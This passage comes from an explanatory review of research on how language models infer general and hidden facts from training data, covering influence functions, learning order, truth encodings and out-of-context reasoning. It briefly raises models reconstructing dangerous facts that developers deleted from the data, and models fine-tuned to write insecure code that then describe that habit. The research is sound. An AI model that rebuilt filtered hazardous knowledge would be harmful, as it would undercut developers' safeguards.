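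The premises did not have more effect on BERT as pretraining went on, although they should have if it had been learning to draw conclusions from them. Towards the end, a training step on "birds can fly" increased the probability of the right and wrong completions for robins equally, and a step on "robins are birds" increased that of the wrong completion more. Over the whole run, BERT still became better at telling right completions from wrong ones. Porada and colleagues conclude that it acquired this knowledge from words that often occur together, such as "robins" and "fly", and not by reasoning from premises.

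Porada and colleagues recognise that one training step is a very small intervention. A model that inferred a general fact from thousands of sentences might not visibly respond to any one of them. The experiment also tested deduction from a general statement to a particular kind of bird, whereas inferring a high-level fact requires induction. After fine-tuning on examples, the same BERT model reached 89% accuracy on a related test, so it was able to learn this kind of deduction.

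Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested trained models on a distinction that sentences leave unmarked. "Tigers are striped" and "cars have radios" have the same form and are both generally true, but stripes are part of what it is to be a tiger, while most cars merely happen to have radios. People are sensitive to the difference. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the truth of "airplanes have wings" at 2.9 on average, and at 2.6 when the sentence said that airplanes have wings because they are airplanes. For "airplanes have passengers", the same rewording lowered the rating from 1.8 to 0.6. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations between words.

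Hu and colleagues compared eight models with human ratings of 208 such statements. Six of the models, from BERT to GPT-2, tracked how common a property is, but hardly distinguished the two kinds of property once the analysis controlled for this. GPT-3.5 distinguished them only marginally (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), and GPT-4 clearly (t = 5.18). GPT-4 was the newest model in the study, and later ones may well do better.

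Hu and colleagues tested the older and newer models differently. For the six older ones, they calculated how similar the network's representations of "airplanes" and "have wings" were. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions as the human participants, so some of the apparent progress could be due to the better method. The change in method can't explain the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because both models answered the same questions. That improvement could be due to size, training data, fine-tuning or something else, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate these causes. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown what allows GPT-4 to succeed.

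### Tracing an answer to its training text

Another approach is to work backwards from a model's answer to the training examples that produced it. The direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, then do the same for every other example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test sentence z′, the estimate is

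influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, which describes how changing each weight would change that loss. ∇L(z′) is the same gradient for the test sentence z′. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Roughly, the score is high if a change to the weights that improves the prediction of z also improves the prediction of z′. The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. For a language model, H is also too large to invert, so researchers approximate it.

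The model is probably relying on stored text if the highest scores go to sentences that share the answer's wording, but it has learned something more general if they go to sentences that share only its structure or idea. Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report in *Under the Influence* that Grosse and colleagues judged the scores to reflect mostly surface features of the text rather than its meaning. However, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that the influential examples shared fewer words with the test sentence in larger models. This would be expected if larger models learn more abstract patterns, but the support is indirect because the scores are estimates and Grosse and colleagues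 did not retrain the models to check them.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as which city is the capital of Poland. For the facts it had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both the country and the city (and, for rarer names, sentences that mentioned only one of them), then trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy on facts with reasonable coverage in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

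Sindlinger and colleagues attribute much of the result to causes other than the second model inferring the deleted facts from other evidence. Their filter may have missed sentences that referred to a place in an unusual way. Deleting sentences about Warsaw also removed a wrong answer that the model might otherwise have given for other countries, so the second model could get the capital of the Czech Republic right where the first had failed. The influence scores only partly helped explain the facts that the second model did lose. Of the ten sentences with the highest scores for each of those facts, 66% mentioned just one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

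The evidence that models learn from indirect examples is stronger for grammar. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in English, such as the rule that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. For each pattern, they used a filter to set aside the training sentences that contained it directly, ranked the remaining sentences by influence, and removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights on everything else, including the direct examples. For comparison, they also removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

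Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and in all five models tested, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. The effect was largely specific to each pattern, as accuracy on the other patterns fell by a median of only 0.3 points. Many of the influential sentences had part of the relevant structure. For the rule about "themselves", one was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but lacks the clause that separates it from its subject in the full pattern. Shared vocabulary was not enough to explain the effect, since removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words reduced accuracy less.

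These models had evidently built up some grammatical rules from sentences that illustrate them only in part. This conclusion calls for caution, however. The largest losses were mostly on patterns that the models had barely learned in the first place, and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples had slipped through the filter. Also, in an earlier study that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training text, and the models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

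Influence functions are poorly suited to tracing a high-level fact. If ten thousand biographies all support the idea that people stay human, removing one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence score near zero even if the model depends on them as a group. Dai and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that redundant training data makes attribution less accurate. Sindlinger and colleagues studied only properties that particular examples carry and left out those that emerge from many examples together, which include high-level facts.

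### Statements hidden in a web corpus

To show that a model inferred from ordinary text that people stay human, a researcher would have to rule out that any document in its training data says so, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the web. A biology textbook may explain that organisms do not change species, and a review of a fantasy novel may remark that men don't turn into beetles. A search for particular phrases would miss most such sentences. The distinction that Hu and colleagues tested has the same problem, because psychologists have been publishing papers with examples of it since at least 2006, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4's training data included them.

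Filtering statements of the general fact out of the corpus and retraining, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with facts about places, would be more convincing, but the result depends on how accurate the filter is. Suppose 5,000 sentences in a corpus state the fact and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 50 might be enough for the model to learn it. A broader filter catches more but also removes the particular cases from which the model was supposed to infer the fact. Grammatical constructions are easier to filter than facts about the world, because a program can recognise a construction from the structure of the sentence, while a fact can be worded in many ways.

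A hidden statement would not prove that the model had learned the fact from it, either, since a model might contain both the statement and the rule without having learned one from the other. In the BERT experiment, training on "birds can fly" had no effect specific to robins. Testing whether the rule came from the statement would require training one model without the statement and another without the particular cases, then comparing how each treats new individuals.

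An invented corpus avoids the problem, but Cacioli and Zhu et al. generated their sentences from a handful of templates, which may lead models to learn shortcuts that would not work on ordinary text. Failure on such a corpus therefore does not show that a model trained on the web would fail.

Training a pretrained model on invented text is a compromise between the two. Zhu and colleagues did this with the original GPT-2, which had learned from web pages, and tested it on new people before and after. It completed 6% of the father-and-son prompts correctly before the training, 38% after training on 30,000 invented family groups and 99% after 50,000. The 6% includes anything the model had learned from web text about fathers and sons in general, so the later improvement must have come mainly from the invented families. The model could still have just become better at naming the other person in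 the prompt, because the test was the same one used for the models trained from scratch.

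## Which does a model learn first, the general rule or the particular cases?

A model may store particular cases first and find the rule in them later, or it may start with a rule that is too broad and learn the exceptions afterwards. The finished model's answers do not show which happened, so researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. The order matters in practice because stopping training early would leave the first kind of model without the rule and the second without the exceptions.

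### Why strong regularities come first

The best-developed theory is about a network much simpler than a language model. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns to predict an item's properties from its name. The network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds, so it can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but the extra layer changes how it learns.

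Their smallest example has four items and seven properties, one of which all four items share (called "grows" here).

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into a sum of simpler tables called modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items, such as animals versus plants, to the properties that vary with it. The mode's singular value, s, is its strength.

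This table has four modes, with strengths √7, √3, 1 and 1. The strongest gives every item the average value of each property, such as 0.5 for "moves" and 0.25 for "flies". The animal–plant mode, with strength √3, adjusts these averages separately for animals and plants, and the two weakest modes separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. Each mode removes an amount of squared error equal to its strength squared, so the modes remove 7, 3, 1 and 1 of the total of 12 present before the network has learned anything.

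Suppose the network has so far learned a mode to strength a, which starts near zero and ends at s. In a two-layer network, a is the product of the mode's strength c in the first layer and its strength d in the second. A change in c affects the output only through d, so gradient descent changes c at a rate proportional to d(s − a). Likewise, it changes d at a rate proportional to c(s − a). If c and d start out equal, they stay equal, and their product follows the equation

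τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a makes growth slow at first, when the mode is barely present in either layer.

While a is small, the equation is close to τ da/dt = 2sa, which describes exponential growth. The mode doubles in strength every (τ ln 2)/2s units of time, so a mode with twice the strength doubles twice as often. If a starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is about

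t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The logarithm changes little from one mode to another, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With a single layer, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a instead, and the time is about τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s. For the table above, with τ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the formulas give these times:

| Mode | Strength | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
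| Average of all items | 2.65 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinction first because it accounts for more of the data. Knowing whether something is an animal or a plant improves the predictions for all four items, while telling a canary from a salmon helps with only two. Saxe and colleagues prove that this order holds for any data generated by a branching process like evolution, in which related items inherit most of their properties from a common ancestor. They also describe data in which neighbouring narrow categories differ so much that the narrow distinctions account for more of the data than the broad ones, and the network then learns the narrow distinctions first.

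### Temporary false beliefs about exceptions

The network learns the modes one after another, so during training it makes some predictions that nothing in its training data supports. The table shows what it would predict if it finished learning each mode before starting the next.

| Modes learned so far | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all items | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
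| … and animal or plant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| … and canary or salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every example of a salmon in the training data shows that it doesn't fly, yet the network's prediction that it does rises from 0 and falls back only when the network learns to tell a canary from a salmon. The prediction would peak at 0.5 if the network learned the modes one at a time, but they overlap, so with the values above it peaks at about 0.43. This can happen because gradient descent reduces the total error rather than each error separately. When the network learns the animal–plant mode, its squared error on "salmon flies" grows from 0.06 to 0.25, but its total squared error on "flies" across all four items falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A one-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

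Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to false beliefs that children hold for a time and can't have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. Their network also resembles children in how far it extends a new fact. If it is taught that an oak has some new property, then by their formula, a network that has learned only the average of all items would extend the property fully to both the rose and the canary. After it learns to separate animals from plants, it still extends the property fully to the rose, but to the canary at only 0.21 of full strength. Once it has learned all four modes, the figures are 0.37 for the rose and 0.14 for the canary.

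The same process could produce an error about caterpillars. In the earlier example, a learner expected caterpillars to keep their form because its corpus left out insects. A half-trained network could make that mistake even with butterflies in its training data, if most animals in that data keep their form. Further training would correct it.

The theory assumes small initial weights, a low learning rate and items whose input codes are unrelated to each other. Saxe and colleagues say their solution does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins, so it cannot be applied directly to fine-tuning a pretrained model.

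### Broad categories first in transformers

Transformers aren't linear, but experiments have found a similar order in them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, whose artificial language appeared in the discussion of compression, built another one to test this. The new language, described in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026), has categories nested at three levels. Every sentence contains a word from each of the groups M, N, P and Q, in that order, plus an unrelated word at one end. Each group has 40 words. The N word determines which half of Q the Q word comes from, and the P word narrows it down to a quarter, or ten words.

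A very small transformer was trained on 95% of the possible sentences and saved every 1,000 steps. Its internal representations of the words had separated into the P and Q groups by step 24,000. The halves had separated by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. These figures come from a single run.

Wang and colleagues then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct group, half and quarter for the last word of unseen sentences. On average, the probability of the group rose first, then that of the half, then that of the quarter. The gaps between these curves matter because all three would have risen together if a model had learned the ten permitted words directly. The order alone isn't evidence, since a group can never have less total probability than a quarter of it.

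One model's predictions at step 15,000 show the gap. For a sentence whose last word had to come from one quarter of Q, the 40 most probable words were exactly the 40 words of Q, but the four quarters were mixed together, so some words that never occur in that context had a higher probability than words that do. This transformer's error was as orderly as the flying salmon, since its mistakes stayed within Q.

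However, the design favours this result in two ways. First, in any sentence, all three preceding words indicate that a Q word comes next, two of them indicate which half, and only one indicates which quarter. The broad categories therefore have the most support, so the result fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues but doesn't show whether the model learned these categories first because they are broad or because they are strongly supported. Second, the model had one layer and represented each word with only four numbers, so it had little room to store particular sentences even if storing them would have been quicker. When Wang and colleagues rearranged the first three groups in all six possible orders, with ten models for each, the models still learned the broad categories first.

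In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for the same order in a model trained on ordinary English. They used checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, from a training run of 400,000 steps. After "she gave the money to the", a trained model predicts a recipient, such as "public" or "family". After "she went to the", it predicts a place, such as "airport". Each verb also tends to be followed by particular words, and Jian and Manning asked whether the model first learned the pattern shared by a class of verbs or the patterns of individual verbs.

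For each verb, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many sentences, then measured how far apart the averages for any two verbs were. The giving verbs as a group separated from the motion verbs 50 steps before verbs within a class, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ. If the model had learned verb by verb, the differences within a class should have appeared first. For another pair of classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", the classes began to separate at the same time as the verbs within them. Verbs within a class then kept diverging until the end of training.

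Fifty steps is a short lead, and some of it may come from how the differences were measured. Jian and Manning detected the difference between classes with a statistical test that picks up small but consistent differences, but they judged differences within a class from an average. Still, the order isn't just a property of English text. When a simple program that only counted which words followed each verb was given more and more of the training text, it showed differences between individual verbs first and clear classes only later.

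Their results on relative clauses show that a model can learn a general rule without learning the most general version first. In "the person that she spoke with", the verb's object has moved to the front, so no object should follow "with". The same rule applies to "the person that she sold the land to". GPT-2 learned the rule separately for each class of verbs, but for all the verbs in a class at once. It learned it at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" and at about step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

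### The plateau before individual facts

Individual people are a harder case than verbs, because a person's birthplace can't be inferred from any class they belong to. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this case with invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used. Throughout training, they tested an eight-layer transformer on newly worded biographies of the same people, so that it couldn't succeed by reciting sentences.

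Training went through three phases. The model very quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as which birthplaces were most common. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach using these frequencies but no information about individuals. The model began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau. A model trained on the Red and Blue corpus would probably begin the same way, by learning only that half the people are Red.

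The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model, like the ideal learner, may have to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts are specific to that person. With more people in the corpus, each one comes up less often. They also suggest that gradient descent gets stuck for a while in a flat region of the loss landscape.

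The model's loss was flat during the plateau, but the network was still changing. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to select which earlier words to draw on. At first, the model's attention favoured words such as "was born in", which are enough to predict a typical birthplace. Over the plateau, it shifted towards the person's name. To test whether learning was held up by this shift, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models from scratch using the attention patterns of a saved checkpoint. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. With patterns from steps 500 or 1,000, they learned more slowly than with those of an untrained model, so learning the averages had temporarily made it harder to learn facts about individuals.

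The model therefore learned something general during the plateau too: a person's name determines their birthplace and employer. No biography contains this rule, which is similar to the overhypothesis about colours. But the model did not learn that an unfamiliar name provides no information. As soon as it started to learn the facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though it was less confident about them than about familiar people. An ideal learner would predict a new person's birthplace from the overall frequencies until it had read something about that person.

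### Stored facts first, truth later

In one experiment, a model learned the particulars well before the abstract property. Researchers have found that a single direction in large language models' internal activations separates true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked how training could produce this direction when no one labels the statements as true or false.

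Their explanation is that false statements tend to occur together. Annotators marked whether each event in a set of news articles had happened, and about 2% had not. Pairs of events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore better predict what follows it.

They tested the idea on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, roughly like "France Paris Churchill British". In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A one-layer transformer learned the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage, it predicted the second subject's correct attribute even when the first attribute was wrong. A direction separating true from false sequences appeared only after about 7,500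 batches, and quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the second subject's correct attribute when the first attribute was false.

The later stage depended on the earlier one, because the model can identify "France Rome" as false only by comparing "Rome" with an attribute it has already stored. The earlier stage also improved the model's predictions far more. With 512 possible attributes, knowing the correct one saves about nine bits per prediction, while knowing whether the sequence is true saves only about 0.08 bits when 99% of sequences are true. Making false sequences rarer reduces that saving further, and when Ravfogel and colleagues did this, the truth direction took longer to appear. It never appeared in these models when every sequence was true.

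The order was the same in slightly larger transformers trained on English sentences about real people and places, one relation at a time. In both experiments, however, "true" meant only that the attribute was the usual one for that subject in the training data. Llama 3 8B, a large pretrained model, gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the explanation predicts. That result shows that false context affects a finished model, but not in what order the model learned.

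### Grammar, stored pairs and classes in one run

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, followed several kinds of general knowledge in the same training run. They invented a formal language with English-like grammar and constraints on which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 things and people and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. They trained a transformer to generate sentences, put shuffled sentences back in order, and write sentences containing given words.

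The model produced grammatical sentences after about 100 iterations. At about 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together. Shortly afterwards, its scores on the two narrower tasks jumped, mainly for sentences that required only the knowledge it had gained so far. The loss also dropped at these points, so the jumps were not just a result of all-or-nothing scoring. Lubana and colleagues conclude that sudden gains on narrow tasks come from learning a general regularity that the tasks share. The timing supports this, but they did not test whether the gains disappear when a model is prevented from learning the grammar.

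The model was much slower to learn which descriptive properties suit which entity. For a long time, it got about 10–15% of these right, no more than it could have achieved by chance or by memorizing the pairs it had seen. Its score then climbed to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorizing the training pairs could have given 20% at most, so the model must have begun to accept pairs it had never seen because the entity and the property belonged to the same class.

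The proposed explanation for the change comes from percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network join up. In this network, each entity and each property is a dot, and a line connects any two that have appeared together. If the model has seen that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer is stoic, a path connects "lawyer" to "walks". With few lines, most dots belong to small separate clusters. Large clusters form once the number of lines reaches roughly the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties. For this language, that is about 4,000 lines, out of about 1.6 million possible pairs within the classes.

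The theory predicts that the change comes later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties, and this held for the model's choice of properties. The model's ability to unscramble descriptive sentences followed a much steeper pattern, which the theory does not explain. Adding descriptive properties did not delay the learning of grammar or of the constraints on subjects, verbs and objects, so the model appears to have learned these separately.

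### Whether the results conflict

In this one run, the model learned the general grammar first, then the particular pairs, then the general classes. The studies above don't disagree if "general" means different things in them.

For Saxe and colleagues, and for Wang and colleagues, the general rule is the average behaviour of a category. A network can learn an average early because every example contributes to it, and the network doesn't need to remember which individual each example was about. Truth is different, because a model has to store facts before it can check statements against them. To learn the classes in the formal language, the model also had to store pairs and link many of them before it could supply the missing ones.

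A model can't learn from an average that colours are permanent, because that rule is about individuals. It has to connect several mentions of the same person, as it does by the end of the plateau in the biography experiment. But that experiment did not test whether a model that reads one fact about a new person expects the fact to remain true, so none of these studies shows whether a model would learn the rule or the individual colours first.

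Whether a model learns the rule or the cases first probably depends on the corpus. With only ten people, a model could memorise every colour early in training, leaving little error for the rule to remove. Cacioli's null result on new nouns is weak evidence that a small corpus has this effect. If the corpus kept introducing new people, that error would not disappear.

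## Can a trained model work out a fact scattered across new documents?

Most of the models described so far started from random weights and learned from one small corpus. A large pretrained model can already answer questions in ordinary English about geography, arithmetic and Python programming before anyone fine-tunes it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such a model can infer a fact from new documents that each contain only a fragment of the evidence. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 and early 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

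If a developer deletes every training sentence that states a dangerous fact, the model might still reconstruct the fact from hints in the sentences that remain. This possibility motivated the experiments.

### From distances to Paris

For the Locations task, the researchers picked five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a random number, so Paris might become City 50337. The training documents compared each hidden city with 500 known ones by distance or compass direction, and none identified the hidden city. In one document, the question is how far Santiago is from City 50337, and the answer is 11,800 kilometres. In another, the question is about direction, and the answer is that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

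A single distance only places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Santiago. A second distance, from Sydney, narrows this to at most two points, and a third determines which is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so that no close neighbour would give away the answer. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that the figures wouldn't match any the model had memorised in pretraining. The model trained once on 25,225 documents, 5,045 for each hidden city.

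The researchers then asked the model which city the number stood for, without including any of these documents in the prompt. GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs with different numbers and wordings. Guessing at random among the five cities would score 20%. The model could also pick out the right city from a list that included others in the same country. Asked to choose a common food of City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%. The documents didn't mention food, so the model had to combine what it had learned about the city with what it had already learned about France.

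Every prompt GPT-3.5 received, in training and in testing, began with a notice that a GPS company encodes cities around the world as numbers and that the assistant has access to their real names. This made the task easier, because the notice implied that City 50337 stood for a real city and the model only had to infer which one.

Success also depended on the cities being famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models mistook it for Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul, so poor resolution can't be the whole explanation. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the error to a bias towards well-known cities left over from pretraining. An ideal learner might start with the same bias but would correct it after seeing thousands of distances.

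### Coins, functions and sums

The other four tasks have the same structure but different kinds of latent. The table gives one example of each and GPT-3.5's score when the researchers asked for the latent directly. The baselines for Locations and Mixture of Functions are the scores expected from random guessing among the options.

| Task | Latent | One training example | Test question | Score | Baseline |
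|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Santiago to City 50337: 11,800 km | Which city is City 50337? | 56% | 20% |
| Coins | The coin KLS lands heads 80% of the time | One flip of KLS: heads | Is 70 or 80 heads in 100 flips more likely? | Low, but above baseline | 50% |
| Functions | A named function divides by 3 and rounds down | Input 16, output 5 | Write the function in Python | 43% | 3% |
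| Mixture of Functions | The outputs come from x − 1 or 3x | −1 → −2, −59 → −60, −87 → −88 | Which of these five functions were in use? | Low, but above baseline | 10% |
| Parity Learning | Eight named variables are each 0 or 1 | The sum of four of them is odd | What is the value of this variable? | 80% | 50% |

Functions produced the clearest results. The model learned 19 functions at once, each with a random six-letter name, from inputs between −99 and 98. It saw each input to each function about 13 times, so it could have predicted the training data perfectly by storing every output. But stored outputs don't include a definition, and the model wrote a correct one 43% of the time. *Connecting the Dots* also reports that it chose the right description in words 74% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Given an output, it produced a matching input 60% of the time, against 11%, although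 the input had always come first in training. Zhu and colleagues' models did much worse when a question reversed the order used in training, but they had to recall arbitrary pairs of names, whereas GPT-3.5 could already undo an addition after pretraining.

The failures on this task followed no obvious pattern. The model could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but never managed x + 5, for which it offered x + 2 or x + 3. In a separate experiment it did well on functions such as x + 883, so large numbers weren't the difficulty. It also struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition, such as −5x + 3. Treutlein and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including noise and the random names, but did not settle on one.

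In Coins, each document records one flip, so the model can learn a coin's bias only from how often each result occurs. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, and the training data had 1,500 documents for each coin. When the researchers asked which of the two it was, every model preferred 0.8, so a user who asked the same question would have got the same answer from all of them. However, the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of the preference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly, which shows that the weights contained information about the bias.

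These models also overestimated the coins' biases. They treated a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as if it landed heads about 97% of the time, and a 70% coin as if it were an 82% coin. An ideal learner would match the actual frequencies, because that minimizes the training loss. The cause might be OpenAI's earlier training of the models or an undisclosed feature of its fine-tuning service.

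Parity Learning resembles a set of simultaneous equations. Each document adds up four to six of the eight variables and records whether the sum is odd or even, which usually isn't enough to determine any one variable. After training on 32,000 such documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a single variable a probability of 80%. It could also use the variables in other programs, such as one that printed different words depending on whether a variable was 0 or 1. But some documents did determine a single variable, because the researchers allowed the same variable to appear more than once in a sum, and a variable that appears twice cancels out. If sums of four, five and six terms were equally common, about 6% of the documents reduced to the value of a single variable, though the model still had to learn that pairs cancel.

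One objection to all these tasks is that the name gives the model a label to attach the evidence to. The Mixture of Functions task has no such name. Each run used two of five functions, and each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two without naming it or mentioning that there were two. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked to select the functions from a list of five, and it had some success at saying how many functions there were. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the layout of the documents may itself have served as a label, since the test questions followed a prompt laid out like the training documents, with the outputs blanked out.

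### Could the model be solving the problem as it answers?

Three features of the design rule out easier ways to reach these scores. The prompt contained none of the training evidence, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the test questions looked nothing like the training documents, except in one test on combining functions. That test proved too hard without practice, so the researchers trained the model on combinations of eight of the functions and tested it on the other eleven (or those of them that return numbers). Even then, the model beat the baseline only modestly.

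The researchers also had to allow for lucky answers. A model that often replied "x + 14" to any question about a function would often be right when that was the answer. For most tests, they therefore also measured how often the model gave a function's correct answer when asked about a different name. A model that had learned the list of 19 functions, but not which name went with which function, would do equally well on both measures.

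The remaining possibility is that the fine-tuned model recalls many of its training documents when it reads the question and works out the unstated fact from them. To test whether this was plausible, the researchers gave the original GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt and asked the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks. On Locations, Coins and Parity Learning it essentially failed, and increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 helped little or not at all.

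GPT-3.5 failed on Parity Learning even though its prompt contained enough evidence. Eight suitable sums can determine eight variables, but with 200 sums in its prompt the model was right only about 60% of the time. If it couldn't solve the problem with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to have solved it from documents it had to remember. More probably, training had already combined the evidence, the second of the two routes Evans described.

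The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally a better way to learn from examples. The fine-tuned models were trained on up to 32,000 relevant documents, and Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to suit fine-tuning and didn't try to improve the prompts. They prevented the model from writing out its reasoning, which would have let it treat the sums as equations and solve them step by step. Newer models also narrowed the gap. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and so did GPT-4o on the part of Locations that the researchers repeated, though GPT-4o still did worse than a fine-tuned model.

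### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much, and on average it beat GPT-3.5 on all four. On Locations, this may be partly because it learned the training task better, with a typical error of about 180 km instead of 280 km. On the other three tasks, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5, so it must have been better at using what it had learned. In Coins, for example, GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones when asked and GPT-3.5 couldn't, though GPT-4 was no better at identifying the exact biases.

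Size may explain the difference, but its effect can't be separated from those of other differences between the two models, which was also true when Hu and colleagues compared them. Results from Llama 3, whose weights are public, are mixed on whether size helps. Treutlein and colleagues trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on Parity Learning, using 12 times as many examples as for the GPT models. Both versions beat the baseline. The smaller one was better at stating the variables' values, while the larger one was better at using them in some other programs.

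Of the four possible results of training, recitation and rewording can't account for these scores, because no document contains the answer in any wording. Naming the city or writing the function is statement. Choosing a dish or finding a function's input is closer to extension, since the model applies the latent to a kind of question that was absent from training. But the extension test for the Red and Blue corpus concerns a new person, and none of the five tasks has an equivalent. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris doesn't help the model identify a sixth city. The latent that the model has to infer from indirect evidence here is a fact about one thing, like Anna Weld's colour. The Functions task comes closest to a high-level fact, because "adds 14" applies to every number, including numbers outside the training range.

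### Models that describe their own habits

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose consistently between two options, for example by always taking the riskier one. The training data contained only the choices. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" could then answer "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws could also state that the code it writes is insecure.

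Here too, the model states the fact it inferred. In one respect this fact is closer to a high-level fact than a city's identity is, because "This model takes the risky option" applies to all the training examples but isn't stated in any of them. The success was not universal, though. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes it as occurring "in some circumstances".

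Researchers disagree about what such an answer shows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that the model must have access to its own internal workings. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) allows for the simpler explanation that training the model to choose risky options also made it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. This explanation seems safer because the model had learned in pretraining that people who make risky choices get called risk-takers, so training on the choices could have made the description more likely without any self-examination.

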